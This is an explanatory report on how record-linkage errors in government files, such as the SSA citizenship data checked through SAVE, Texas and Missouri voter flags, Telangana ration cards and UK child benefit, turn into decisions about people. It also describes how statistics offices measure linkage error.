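Offices often treat agreement between two files as a sign that both are right, which works only if the files got their information separately. Suppose 90% of a group are citizens, so the odds that a member is a citizen are 9 to 1. If a file lists 99% of citizens as citizens, but also 10% of non-citizens, a "citizen" entry multiplies those odds by 9.9, to about 89 to 1. A second, independent file of the same quality would raise them to about 880 to 1. If the second file copied the first, the odds stay at 89 to 1, and anyone who counts both entries will believe that errors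 are about ten times rarer than they are.

The same problem can arise when an office trains a linkage model on its own past links. If the old software failed to link the records of women who changed their surnames, those pairs appear in the training data as different people. The model learns to reject such pairs, and a test against the old links counts the rejections as correct. The Missouri cancer test had a milder form of the problem, because its annotators saw only the pairs that the older software had proposed.

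### The Social Security clean-up

In October 2026 the US Social Security Administration (SSA) announced changes to its central file that could create a loop of this kind. The file holds nearly 390 million records, and government agencies across the country use it to check who people are. *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) reports that the SSA had added 17 million missing dates of death and filled in missing citizenship information on about 25 million records. It was also correcting the citizenship status on another 8.5 million. The announcement mentions data from other government systems but no language model.

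Missing death information can make dead people appear to be alive in Social Security records. EconoTimes' *Social Security Administration Says It Corrected Nearly 15% of Active SSNs* (2026) cites a 2023 audit that found no death information for 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier, although the agency's own records suggested that most of them were dead. Fox Business' *DOGE works to clean up Social Security database* reports that the file listed more than 12.3 million people aged 120 or over in March 2025. Anyone who assumed that people without a recorded death were alive would have greatly overcounted the very old.

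The agency took the 17 million dates from its own systems and from the State Department. It is unclear whether they include dates for the 3.2 million people listed as 120 or older whom officials marked as dead in 2025. Marking people dead because of their listed age is a form of imputation. It is almost always right, but it would wrongly mark as dead a living woman whose birth year a clerk had typed as 1898 instead of 1989. Researchers who study death rates would need to know which dates came from a death record and which, if any, were estimates.

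The citizenship fields came from SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) service that agencies use to check people's citizenship and immigration status. Many of the gaps are probably old. SSA began recording citizenship only in 1981, and people generally don't have to report later changes, according to Route Fifty's *DHS expanding citizenship system for voter verification, despite concerns about potential disenfranchisement* (2025).

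Until 2025 SAVE relied on records from DHS, the State Department and the Justice Department. In May of that year the government connected it to SSA's file, mainly so that states could check their voter rolls. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a bulk check now works like this:

1. An agency uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
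2. SAVE sends them to SSA, which searches its file and returns a citizenship code along with other details.
3. If SSA's file shows a citizen, SAVE stops there and answers "U.S. Citizen (per SSA Record)".
4. If the file suggests a non-citizen and a DHS number is available, SAVE searches immigration records too.
5. If there is no DHS number, SAVE asks the agency for more information.

The court set this version aside in June 2026, but the Supreme Court stayed that ruling in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), so this version can run during the appeal.

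SAVE draws on SSA's file, and SSA fills gaps in that file from SAVE. It is not public whether any of the 25 million answers relied on SSA's own data. Answers about naturalised citizens need not have, because DHS keeps its own immigration case files, in systems that the American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) lists. A naturalisation record there gives SSA new evidence. SAVE has less to draw on for people born in the United States. Most of them have no DHS number, and before 2025 SAVE generally could not look them up. It may have had a passport record from the State Department. Otherwise, it might have inferred citizenship from the place of birth in SSA's file, which would usually be correct but would give SSA no new information.

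The loop is more worrying for later checks. Once SSA has copied a "citizen" answer from SAVE, the next agency to ask will receive "U.S. Citizen (per SSA Record)" and may take it as independent confirmation from SSA. SAVE stops there, so it will never look for evidence that the entry is wrong. A wrong "non-citizen" entry is more likely to be corrected, because SAVE goes on to search immigration records if it has the person's DHS number. This difference follows from the steps the court described, and nobody has published a count of either error.

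The file appears to have contained many errors before the clean-up. MALDEF, a Latino civil rights organisation, cites a 2006 estimate by SSA's inspector general that it listed about 3.3 million citizens as non-citizens. DHS staff warned in internal documents in 2025 that "shortfalls in data accuracy" in SSA's citizenship data could produce false results. The Supreme Court accepted that the SSA record of one of the League's members does not show that she has become a citizen. The 8.5 million corrections under way may fix many such cases, if SSA is making them from naturalisation records.

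SSA's announcement gives no error rate for any of the new values. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the groups that sued over SAVE told the Supreme Court that the government had not released one for that system either. The nearest published figure comes from an examination of SAVE's voter checks. It found that 22% of the people flagged as possible non-citizens were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). This figure can't be applied to the 25 million records because it covers only the people SAVE flagged, a small and unusual group, and doesn't measure how often SAVE wrongly reports that someone is a citizen.

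Comparing SSA's file with SAVE can't reveal errors in the copied fields, because the two will agree whether those fields are right or wrong. Checking a random sample of 2,000 updated records against birth and naturalisation certificates would give a usable estimate of the error rate. If 1% were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about half a percentage point, and 1% of 25 million is 250,000 people. SSA could also record the source of each citizenship field, so that SAVE could ignore any value it had supplied itself.

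## How a record error becomes a decision about a person

A wrong citizenship code can stay in a Social Security file for forty years without affecting anyone, until an office uses it to decide whether someone may vote. The best-documented recent example is the use of SAVE, the US service that checks citizenship, on state voter rolls. Record errors led to decisions about people in much the same way in an Indian ration-card system and a British crackdown on child benefit. All three relied on database look-ups, conventional matching or fixed rules, not on language models.

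### From a link to a stopped payment

Suppose the benefit office acts on the false match between Marta Nowak's tax entry and a stranger's claim:

1. Software joins the two entries. A rule then flags the claim, because there is now a salary beside it.
2. A caseworker opens the file and reads "undeclared earnings". The screen doesn't show that the birth years differ, or how likely the link was to be right.
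3. The office writes to the stranger, giving her 30 days to prove that the salary isn't hers.
4. She has moved and never sees the letter. After 30 days the office stops her payments and records a confirmed case of undeclared earnings.

The match probability disappears at the second step, and nobody can recover it later. At the third step, the office asks the stranger for something she may not be able to produce, such as a letter from an employer she has never heard of. The fourth step creates a new record that looks like proof. If the office later counts its successes or trains a fraud model on closed cases, her case will be included.

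Robodebt also left people to disprove a calculation, and the notices in West Bengal left voters to disprove a "logical discrepancy".

### Why nearly half the flags can be wrong

Suppose a state checks 18 million people to find the 2,000 who meet some criterion. The check finds all 2,000, but it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, about 1,800 people. The state now has a list of 3,800 names, and 47% of the people on it were flagged by mistake.

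A vendor could truthfully call this check 99.99% accurate. A caseworker might take that to mean that a flagged person is almost certainly guilty, when the chance is 2,000 / 3,800, or 53%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of true cases and the false-flag rate, still assuming that the check finds every true case among the 18 million.

| True cases | False-flag rate | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
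|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 1,800 | 47% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 1,800 | 78% |
| 20,000 | 0.01% | 1,800 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.001% | 180 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 36,000 | 95% |

To reduce the share of flags that are wrong to 5% with 2,000 true cases, the check could wrongly flag only about one person in 170,000, and few files about people are accurate enough for that.

The average rate also does not show who gets flagged. If a tenth of the 18 million are immigrants who have become citizens, and they receive all the false flags, their risk of a false flag is one in 1,000 and everyone else's is zero.

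### The 2025 overhaul of SAVE

Before 2025, SAVE was of little use to election officials because they had to pay for searches, run them one at a time and enter an immigration number that isn't on voter registration forms. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give states free access to citizenship data. DHS launched a new version of SAVE on 22 May that added Social Security records and let a state upload its whole voter roll. "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks," a DHS official said on a call, according to a recording that ProPublica obtained for its joint investigation with The Texas Tribune. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that DHS later added passport records.

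*Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program* (Hanna, 2026) reports that states had run at least 67 million registrations through the system by May 2026. At least 25 states accounted for 60 million, and North Carolina for 7.4 million. The 60 million checks flagged about 24,000 people as potential noncitizens, or 400 per million registrations. All the checks, including North Carolina's, flagged about 384,000 voters as possibly dead.

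Those death flags are 16 times as numerous, and they can be wrong too. Domingo Garcia, a Dallas lawyer who has voted for 50 years, lost his registration without explanation and suspects that officials thought he was dead. If 1% of the death flags are wrong, nearly 4,000 living voters are marked as dead.

For each voter, the Social Security Administration (SSA) tells DHS whether the Social Security number, name and birth date matched, and sends a one-letter citizenship code, which may be blank. The list of fields given by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia doesn't include the date of that code. A code from 1985 therefore looks the same as one from last year, although someone who was a noncitizen in 1985 may have become a citizen since.

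SAVE then reduces these fields to a short reply. It may return a request for more information both for a woman whose old record lists her as a noncitizen and for a woman whose record SSA can't find. Under DHS's template agreement, the state must ask the voter for proof of citizenship after any reply other than "U.S. citizen". One Texas voter's notice, quoted by the court, left out the uncertainty and stated that SAVE records showed the recipient was not a US citizen.

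### Texas: 2,724 flags

Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that 2,724 of them were potential noncitizens. The secretary of state's office sent the names to the counties without reviewing them. Its spokesperson said this was because the office isn't an investigative agency. The state's Department of Public Safety (DPS), which issues driving licences, could have provided a good check, because it requires proof of citizenship from anyone who registers to vote there and keeps a copy. Some counties asked DPS to check its records, while others sent voters letters demanding proof without checking with DPS.

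The number of citizens on the list grew as officials checked more of it.

| Place | What officials had checked | Flagged voters shown to be citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 97 counties, early 2026 | DPS records or replies to letters | just over 5% |
| Travis County, December 2025 | DPS records | 11 of 97 (11%) |
| Denton County, early 2026 | replies and registration forms | 12 of 84 (14%) |
| Whole state, September 2026 | DPS records, county findings and newer passport data | 578 of 2,724 (21%) |

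In some small counties most of the flags were wrong: six of eleven in Moore County, and all three in Duval County.

For Travis County, which includes Austin, the court instead put the share of flagged voters who had already proved their citizenship at 25%, a number from the plaintiffs' complaint that Texas did not dispute. The figures probably differ because about a quarter of the 97 had registered through DPS, which then found proof on file for 11 of them. The Texas Tribune (2025) found that hundreds of flagged voters across the state had registered that way. But DPS also issues licences to immigrants who are not citizens, so registering there is weaker evidence of citizenship than a copy of a passport. The 11% is the safer figure for documented proof, and it is a minimum because a citizen may have no papers at DPS.

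The statewide total comes from *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026). The state also referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting to the attorney general. That leaves 2,029 people whom the state had neither confirmed as citizens nor referred. Some are certainly noncitizens, and others may be citizens who never answered.

If all 2,029 were noncitizens, SAVE would have wrongly flagged only one Texas voter in 31,000, a third of the rate in the invented example. Even so, more than one flag in five was wrong.

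Texas could have cleared most of the wrongly flagged citizens without sending them letters asking for proof of citizenship if it had waited two months and run the 2,724 names again. The state's press release, quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026), attributes 506 of the 578 confirmations to passport information that DHS added to SAVE after the state's first run. DHS had that information by about December 2025.

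If the 22% share of citizens that News From The States reported among flagged people held for all 24,000 potential noncitizens nationally, about 5,300 of them would be citizens. That is one in every 11,000 registrations checked, close to the 0.01% in the example. But officials in some states checked their lists much more carefully than those in others, so the true number could be well above or below 5,300.

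DHS has also announced its own lists of supposed noncitizen voters, which shrank when states checked them. It claimed to have found 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of four states, but its later messages to those states indicated that the data were preliminary, according to Texas Public Radio's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026). Groves (2026) reports in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of the roughly 2,500 people on the Georgia list had only applied to register and were never on the roll. Nevada officials said that all 185 people DHS had named there were citizens, according to Rivas in *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada*. These lists may not have come from SAVE.

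### Missouri: restrictions before checks

Missouri searched only about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to suspect. This may have made the search less reliable, because many people who once gave a state office some sign of being foreign later became citizens, and theirs are the records SSA is likely to have wrong. Narrowing a search usually has the opposite effect, because true cases are more common in a smaller, better-chosen group.

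In early November 2025 DHS wrote to Missouri and four other states to correct some of its results. Missouri then sent the corrected lists to its counties and told them to block the flagged voters from voting while the state checked. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, pulled the registration form of the second person on her list. It had the initials of one of her staff, who had registered the man at his naturalisation ceremony.

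About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House to object. In January 2026 the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the others. Boone County's list fell from 74 names to 33, and St Louis County's from 691 to 133. If everyone who came off the St Louis County list was a citizen, four in five of its flags were wrong. When asked whether restricting voters before verifying the results had been a problem, Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that was a "good point".

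### What an unanswered letter proves

Anthony Nel, a Texas voter, came to the United States from South Africa at the age of eight and became a citizen at 16, when his parents did. In October 2025 he received a letter, in an envelope that looked to him like junk mail, giving him 30 days to prove his citizenship. His passport had expired, the new one took longer than that to arrive, and his county cancelled his voter registration.

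Texas cancelled the registrations of flagged voters who didn't reply within 30 days, according to The Texas Tribune. In the summer of 2026, the head of the state's association of election officials said there was still no exact count of how many registrations had been cancelled. Earlier, the governor had announced that Texas had removed 6,500 noncitizens from the rolls, but the state had identified only 581 of those people as noncitizens. The Texas Tribune reports that the rest had not replied to a notice.

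Failing to answer the letter is weak evidence that a person is a noncitizen. Suppose that, on the invented list of 2,000 noncitizens and 1,800 citizens, 90% of the noncitizens ignore the letter, and so do 40% of the citizens, because they have moved, lost their papers or taken it for a scam. Then 2,520 people don't reply, and 720 of them, or 29%, are citizens. A failure to reply therefore raises the chance that a flag is right from 53% to 71%. The 40% is a guess, but in the six London practices mentioned earlier, nearly 40% of patients took more than six months to register a new address.

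Officials in Denton County got a clear answer about the citizenship of 26 of 84 flagged voters. Twelve were citizens, and 14 had marked on their forms that they were not, so election staff should never have registered them. The citizenship of the other 58 is unknown. Frank Phillips, who runs the county's elections, removed those who missed the deadline, as the state instructed, but told reporters that his "gut feeling is more of these are citizens than not".

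States differ in how they treat flagged voters who don't respond. The table is based on Hanna's account and, for Missouri, on reporting by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune.

| State | What a flag leads to |
|---|---|
| Texas | A letter, then cancellation if no proof arrives within 30 days |
| Missouri | At first, a temporary bar on voting; later, a plan to send letters allowing 90 days |
| Kansas | A pending registration; the voter can cast a ballot, but officials set it aside and may not count it |
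| Ohio | Prompt cancellation once the secretary of state identifies the voter as a noncitizen |
| North Carolina | A hearing before any cancellation |

Texas gives voters a chance to answer before it cancels a registration, but of these states only North Carolina requires a hearing.

### The government's case

Brian Broderick, who leads the DHS division that runs SAVE, told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that the system confirms citizens where it can, and that for people it can't confirm, "it's up to you to determine" whether they stay on the roll. Republican officials describe the search as a first step that identifies registrations worth investigating.

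SAVE does find noncitizens. Polk County in Florida confirmed 69 flagged people as noncitizens and removed them within a year, according to PolitiFact. Several Texas clerks found people their own offices had registered by mistake and no other check had caught. Texas called its access a "game-changer" and referred 33 possible noncitizen voters within weeks, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *After Gaining Access to SAVE Database, Secretary Nelson Refers Potential Noncitizen Voting* (2025). The state's elections director, Christina Adkins, acknowledged in 2026 that some of the information was inaccurate but said most of it agreed with DPS records. Kansas Secretary of State Scott Schwab, who once doubted that noncitizen voting was a serious problem, now calls SAVE one of the most important tools states have.

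Supporters also argue that the burden on a wrongly flagged citizen is small. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, says that such voters need only show proof of citizenship to get their registration back immediately. In Texas they can do so at the polling place. That is a fair answer for someone who has a valid passport at hand, but Nel had to wait for his.

One supporter quoted by The Washington Times (2026) compared SAVE and E-Verify, which employers use to check new workers, favourably with other government programmes. The government reports that E-Verify wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 people. That rate may be tolerable when an employer checks one new worker, but if a check of 18 million voters wrongly flagged 2 in 1,000, it would flag 36,000 eligible people, as in the last row of the base-rate table.

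The weakness in the government's case is that each office relied on the next one to check the record. DHS left the decision to the states, Texas left the investigation to the counties, and many counties left voters to prove their own citizenship. Texas told the court that it never cancels a registration on SAVE's reply alone because it carries out "additional verification" first, but for many of the people on its list, that verification was the letter asking them for proof.

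### The case in the courts

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for them and set the expanded system aside. She found that it broke the law in three ways:

- The Social Security Act makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential, and SAVE disclosed them.
- The Privacy Act generally bars agencies from sharing records without consent for purposes unrelated to the one they collected them for. It also requires 30 days' notice and a chance to comment before a new use begins. DHS published its notice five months after the launch.
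- The agencies had not considered the people who relied on the old rules, such as naturalised citizens who had no reason to think that an outdated Social Security record could affect their vote. This made the change "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Sooknanan did not decide a separate claim that the data were too inaccurate for the Privacy Act's standards. Accuracy mattered mainly to whether the plaintiffs could sue. The government pointed out that the plaintiffs had found only four Texans who had to confirm their citizenship, and that those people could correct their records. She held that having to do so was itself an injury.

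The dispute over the merits concerns a section of a 1996 immigration law under which, despite any other law, no official or agency may "prohibit, or in any way restrict" the sending of citizenship information to DHS. Sooknanan read this as banning obstruction without itself authorising a new database. She noted that the same law set up a narrow, temporary scheme for checking workers' Social Security numbers, which Congress would hardly have needed if agencies could already share everything.

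She refused on 8 July to suspend her ruling during the appeal. Meanwhile, another federal judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana under an earlier settlement. A divided appeals court also refused to suspend her ruling in early September. It found that the public interest "does not favor interim restoration" of a system the government hadn't strongly shown to be lawful, according to EPIC's *Appeals court rejects Trump administration effort to reinstate SAVE voter purge database* (2026).

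On 25 September the Supreme Court granted the stay. The majority agreed that the plaintiffs could probably sue but thought they would probably lose. It read the 1996 law as overriding the confidentiality rules, because otherwise an official would break one law by sharing the information and another by withholding it. The law also requires DHS to answer states that ask about someone's citizenship. Justice Jackson, dissenting, argued that the 1996 law doesn't apply when a statute itself makes a record confidential, because no official or agency is restricting it.

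PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) described the order as a temporary win for the administration before the midterm elections. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that election experts expected little immediate effect. The earlier rulings had never stopped states from pursuing the names they already had. The majority's reasons for granting the stay did not depend on how often SAVE is wrong.

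### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

In the southern Indian state of Telangana, families' access to subsidised food depended on the disputed records. The state built a system, Samagra Vedika, that uses entity resolution (record linkage) to join a person's records from many departments. Officials used it to look for households that broke the rules for a ration card, for example by owning a car.

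The Reporters' Collective investigated the system with Al Jazeera in 2024. They met Bismillah Bee, whose family lost its card because the software had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Families had to prove that they were entitled to the food, and officials often preferred the software's result even after families had proved this.

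Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.8 million cards, though it is unclear how many cancellations Samagra Vedika caused. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check cancelled cards in the field. About 490,000 households applied. By July 2022 officials had checked about 206,000 and found about 15,500 of them, or 7.5%, eligible.

That is a lower error rate than the Texas flags had, but the two figures measure different things. Officials visited years after many of the cancellations, so they could see whether a family qualified in 2022 but not whether it had qualified when it lost its card. Most families with cancelled cards never applied for a check. The 7.5% therefore can't be extended to all 1.8 million. The court-ordered visits did find about 15,500 eligible households that had been without cards, in some cases probably for years.

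### Child benefit and the missing journey home

The UK tax authority, HMRC, pays child benefit to parents who live in the country, and a claimant who goes abroad for more than eight weeks usually loses it. In 2025 HMRC began comparing claims with Home Office records of international travel. A pilot had stopped payments to about 2,600 people, and the government expected the full programme to save £350 million over five years.

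HMRC suspended payments to about 23,500 claimants that year. The Guardian and the Belfast news site The Detail reported that thousands of them were living in the UK. The travel data showed them leaving but had no record of their return, so HMRC assumed they had emigrated. Some had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border that has no routine passport checks. Others had booked a flight and never boarded it.

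This is the mistake of treating a missing link as evidence that something didn't happen, which also makes dead patients look alive. Few families emigrate in any year and millions take holidays, so even a low rate of missing return records can mean that many of the families flagged never emigrated. If 4 million claimant families go abroad and come back, and one return in 200 is missing from the data, 20,000 families will wrongly appear to have left for good.

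HMRC could have caught many of the errors with its own payroll records, since a parent whose employer deducts tax every month has probably not moved abroad. It had dropped that check to speed up the process. After the reports, it apologised, brought the check back and said it would give people a month to reply before suspending their payments. A family that depends on the money and is wrongly flagged now has to deal with a letter and some paperwork, instead of losing several weeks' benefit.

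### How far officials defer to the software

A human official could have stopped each of these errors. Research on whether officials stop such errors has had mixed results, and it concerns scores and predictions from conventional software.

The strongest sign that clerks defer to software comes from Poland, where a program once sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. They may usually have agreed with the software, but lack of time and fear of having to justify a change to a supervisor also seem to have played a part.

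*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in which Dutch participants received advice on invented cases. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, including in the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. In one of the experiments with members of the public, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whichever source they were told it came from. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had helped to single out minority families, was still on their minds.

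Real caseworkers can also catch errors. At a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overruling them required a supervisor's approval. Staff had the caller's account and the family's history, so they could see that the score didn't fit.

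The Missouri clerks were in a similar position. Lennon could overrule SAVE because she had the man's registration form, and her colleagues recognised neighbours on their lists. The Board of Election Commissioners in the city of St Louis changed no one's status, as its lawyer had advised. A caseworker whose screen shows only the flag has no other evidence to check it against. If a language model wrote the case summary, she might see only a fluent sentence about the original reply, not the reply itself. None of these studies tested whether officials defer more to a flag that comes with reasons.

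To catch a record error, reviewers need time and permission to question the data, as well as evidence. Senator Padilla's office (2026) has published allegations from an anonymous whistleblower at the immigration agency that runs SAVE, about a separate drive to find unlawful voters. The whistleblower says officers must investigate 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes each, and must accept the data they receive as accurate. The training materials reportedly state that some of these people are US citizens, and an officer can enter them in a federal law-enforcement database. If the allegations are true, officers have too little time to find errors and cannot act on any they do find.

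## How statistics offices measure linkage error

The US government has not released an error rate for SAVE, but statistics offices have estimated error rates for their own linked files since at least the 1990s. They have no sure way of checking their links, since they would have used it to make the links in the first place, as *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron, 2021) points out. Each method therefore either finds only some of the errors or estimates their number indirectly, and offices usually combine several. Almost all of these methods date from the period when offices linked records by fixed rules or probabilistic linkage, and every measured error rate below comes from such a system, not from a language model.

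### Gold samples

The most direct method is to hide a reliable identity number, link the files without it, and use the number to check the links. *Accuracy of Probabilistic Linkage Using the Enhanced Matching System for Public Health* describes such a test on English tuberculosis records, in which 1,071 pairs shared an NHS number. Probabilistic software with some manual review found 1,066 of them, a recall of 99.5%. It also linked two pairs whose NHS numbers differed. In both, the forename, surname, birth date, sex and address agreed, so the mistake was probably in the NHS number.

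Two doubtful cases in 1,068 links hardly matter, except to an office aiming for a precision of 99.99%. The gold sample would then have a higher error rate than the links it was meant to check.

A gold sample must also resemble the rest of the file. One study of infections among children in intensive care used laboratory records, of which only 51% had an NHS number. Only two of the 22 laboratories could supply complete details, so the gold sample came from them. Laboratories that record every NHS number probably take more care with names and birth dates too, in which case the sample makes the linkage look more accurate than it is. Doidge and colleagues note that an office usually cannot test whether its sample is representative.

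The US Census Bureau has an unusually good source of known answers in records with high-quality Social Security numbers. Its Person Identification Validation System searches reference files built largely from Social Security records, and replaces each person's name and number with an anonymous key that is the same in every file. Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014), in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, used the high-quality records to fit a model that treats the scores of true and false links as two overlapping curves. The part of the "false" curve above the threshold gives the false-match rate without clerical review. But people without a Social Security number can't be in such a sample, so the estimate doesn't cover how often the system gives one of them somebody else's key.

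### Clerical review

Where records have no reliable ID number, offices rely on clerical review, and how well it works depends on what else the records contain. ONS's *Quality issues related to linkage of administrative data* gives an invented example. The census lists Johnathan Smith-Jones, a married chef born on 1 April 1992. A later survey lists John Smith, a divorced student born on 1 April 1991, at another address. Both forms give the same address for a year earlier and list the same ten-year-old, Fred Smith, in the household, so a clerk can be confident that this is one man. Health, school and university records don't include marital status or children, so a clerk who had only those records couldn't rule out two different men.

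The survey in the example is the Census Coverage Survey, a separate count in a sample of areas that ONS uses to estimate how many people the census missed. If the census counts A people in an area, the survey counts B, and C people are in both, then

estimated population = A × B / C

Suppose one list has 950,000 people (A), a second has 100,000 (B), and the linkage finds 95,000 people in both (C). The population estimate, A × B / C, is one million. If the linkage misses 1% of the people who are in both lists, C falls to 94,050 and the estimate rises to about 1,010,000, which is about 10,000 too high. ONS therefore set very strict targets for 2021.

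| Linkage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Census to coverage survey: target | 99.99% | 99.75% |
| Census to coverage survey: result | 99.963% | 99.959% |
| Census and coverage survey to administrative records | 99.4% to 99.7% | 99.1% to 99.7% |

Recall was comfortably above its target, and precision was slightly below. Precision was 99.995% for the automatic links and 99.352% for the clerical ones. Together with the overall figure, these imply that clerks made about one link in twenty but nearly nine in ten of the false matches. The clerks had the harder cases, because they were given the pairs that the software couldn't settle.

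The last row covers the Demographic Index, a list that ONS builds by combining health, education and other records. The figures are ranges because some of the clerks' decisions were subjective. Precision among the clerical links was between 92.2% and 95.6%. ONS assumed that the automatic links were all correct, because during development it had removed or tightened any rule that produced a wrong link. But a rule that made no errors on the pairs examined could still make errors on others. ONS also considers these results a best case, because one side of the linkage still had the census answers, which gave the clerks more information than they would have when linking two administrative files.

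An office can measure how subjective clerks' judgments are by having two clerks review the same links without seeing the software's scores or each other's answers. Suppose they review 1,000 links. The first clerk calls 40 of them false, the second calls 35 false, and 28 are on both lists. The clerks agree on 981 links overall, but on only 28 of the 47 that at least one of them called false. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Precision is 97.2% if only the links that both clerks rejected are false, and 95.3% if all 47 are.

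The coverage-survey formula also applies here and gives 40 × 35 / 28 = 50 false links, so both clerks missed about three. This estimate assumes that neither clerk rejects a correct link and that they miss false links independently. Two people looking at the same poor record will tend to miss the same errors, so the true number is probably higher.

Clerical review is better at estimating precision than recall because clerks usually see only the pairs the software proposes, as in the Missouri cancer test.

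Clerks can't review every link, so it matters which ones they check. Suppose a file has 900,000 safe links, of which 0.1% are wrong, and 100,000 doubtful ones, of which 20% are wrong. If clerks split 1,000 reviews in proportion to group size, they will check only 100 doubtful links, and the standard error of the estimated overall error rate will be 0.41 percentage points. Neyman allocation gives each group a share of the reviews proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its right-or-wrong results. This assigns 584 of the 1,000 reviews to doubtful links and cuts the standard error to 0.22 points.

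But the office needs a rough error rate for each group before it starts. Thomson and Wray (2026), in *Pilot Samples for Estimation of Linkage Error*, tested small pilots at ONS and found that about 30 pairs per group were enough. For the same total effort, the margin of error was 0.85%, compared with 0.93% when clerks sampled in proportion to group size. The gain is modest, but proportional sampling would need about 20% more pairs to match it. A pilot of 30 pairs will usually find no errors in a group with a very low error rate, so the office still has to set a minimum number of reviews there.

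Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics office, found clerical review slow and inconsistent for its Integrated Data Infrastructure, a research database that joins records from many public bodies. *Using Logistic Regression to Estimate the False Positive Rate in The IDI* (Lin, Song and Wang) describes a replacement, SoLinks. It estimates the chance that each link is correct from how well four fields agree, including first name, last name and sex. Averaging those chances over all links gives the precision. Such a model has to learn from links that people have already judged correct or incorrect, so mistakes in those judgments carry over into its estimates.

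### People whose answer is already known

Sometimes an office knows that certain people must have a link, or can't have one. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* (Harron, Doidge and Goldstein, 2020) describes a study that linked prisoners to a register of deaths. The researchers knew that 311 of the prisoners had died in prison, and the linkage found 275 (88.4%) of those deaths. They also knew that 7,558 were alive and still in prison, and the linkage wrongly linked 23 (0.3%) of them to a death record.

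With these two rates, researchers can correct a death rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − 0.003) / (0.884 − 0.003)

Suppose 5% of prisoners with a psychiatric history appear to have died, compared with 1% of the others. The corrected rates are 5.3% and 0.8%, which makes the first group's risk 6.7 times the second's instead of five times. False links add about the same number of deaths per thousand living people to both groups, which makes the groups look more alike. The correction uses the same two error rates for both groups, though prisoners with a psychiatric history may well be harder to link. It also assumes that people who die in prison have records of the same quality as those who die after release.

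A Brazilian study used the same check and found a much higher rate of false links. It submitted the records of 1,046 women whose pregnancies had not ended in a live birth, and 124 (12%) linked to a birth record.

If every record in a file should have a match, an office can check for linkage error across the whole file by comparing the linked records with the unlinked ones. Researchers in New South Wales linked 99% of their hospital records for mothers and babies. Stillbirths, premature births and births in private hospitals were over-represented among the few thousand records that did not link. The comparison is misleading when some people have no matching record to find, as when linking to a register of deaths.

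Stats NZ's *Linking 2023 Census responses to the Integrated Data Infrastructure* (2024) reports that the agency linked 98.8% of individual census forms to a central list of about 11 million people who have ever lived in New Zealand. Some of the people whose forms weren't linked may not be on the list, so Stats NZ estimated the missed matches using only people who were almost certainly on it. These people were born in New Zealand or had arrived since 1997 from one of four places whose citizens need no visa, and they either reported taxable income or were under 15. The software missed 0.94% of them.

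Stats NZ assumes that the rate it measured for one group applies to everybody else. But that group excludes immigrants who needed a visa, some of whom probably have names that are harder to match. An independent clerical review estimated that 0.8% of links were false, up from 0.6% in 2018. With nearly 4.3 million linked forms, that means Stats NZ joined about 34,000 people's census answers to someone else's record.

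The published linkage rates were similar, at 99.0% for Europeans, 98.3% for Māori and 97.9% for Pacific peoples. These rates can't show whether the software worked equally well for all three groups, because they count false links as successes and don't separate missed matches from people who weren't on the list.

### Impossible links

Some links are impossible, however closely the names match. A patient can't enter hospital after dying, or be in two distant hospitals at once. In New Zealand, some children under five in the 2023 census were indirectly linked to a response from the 2018 census, which took place before they were born.

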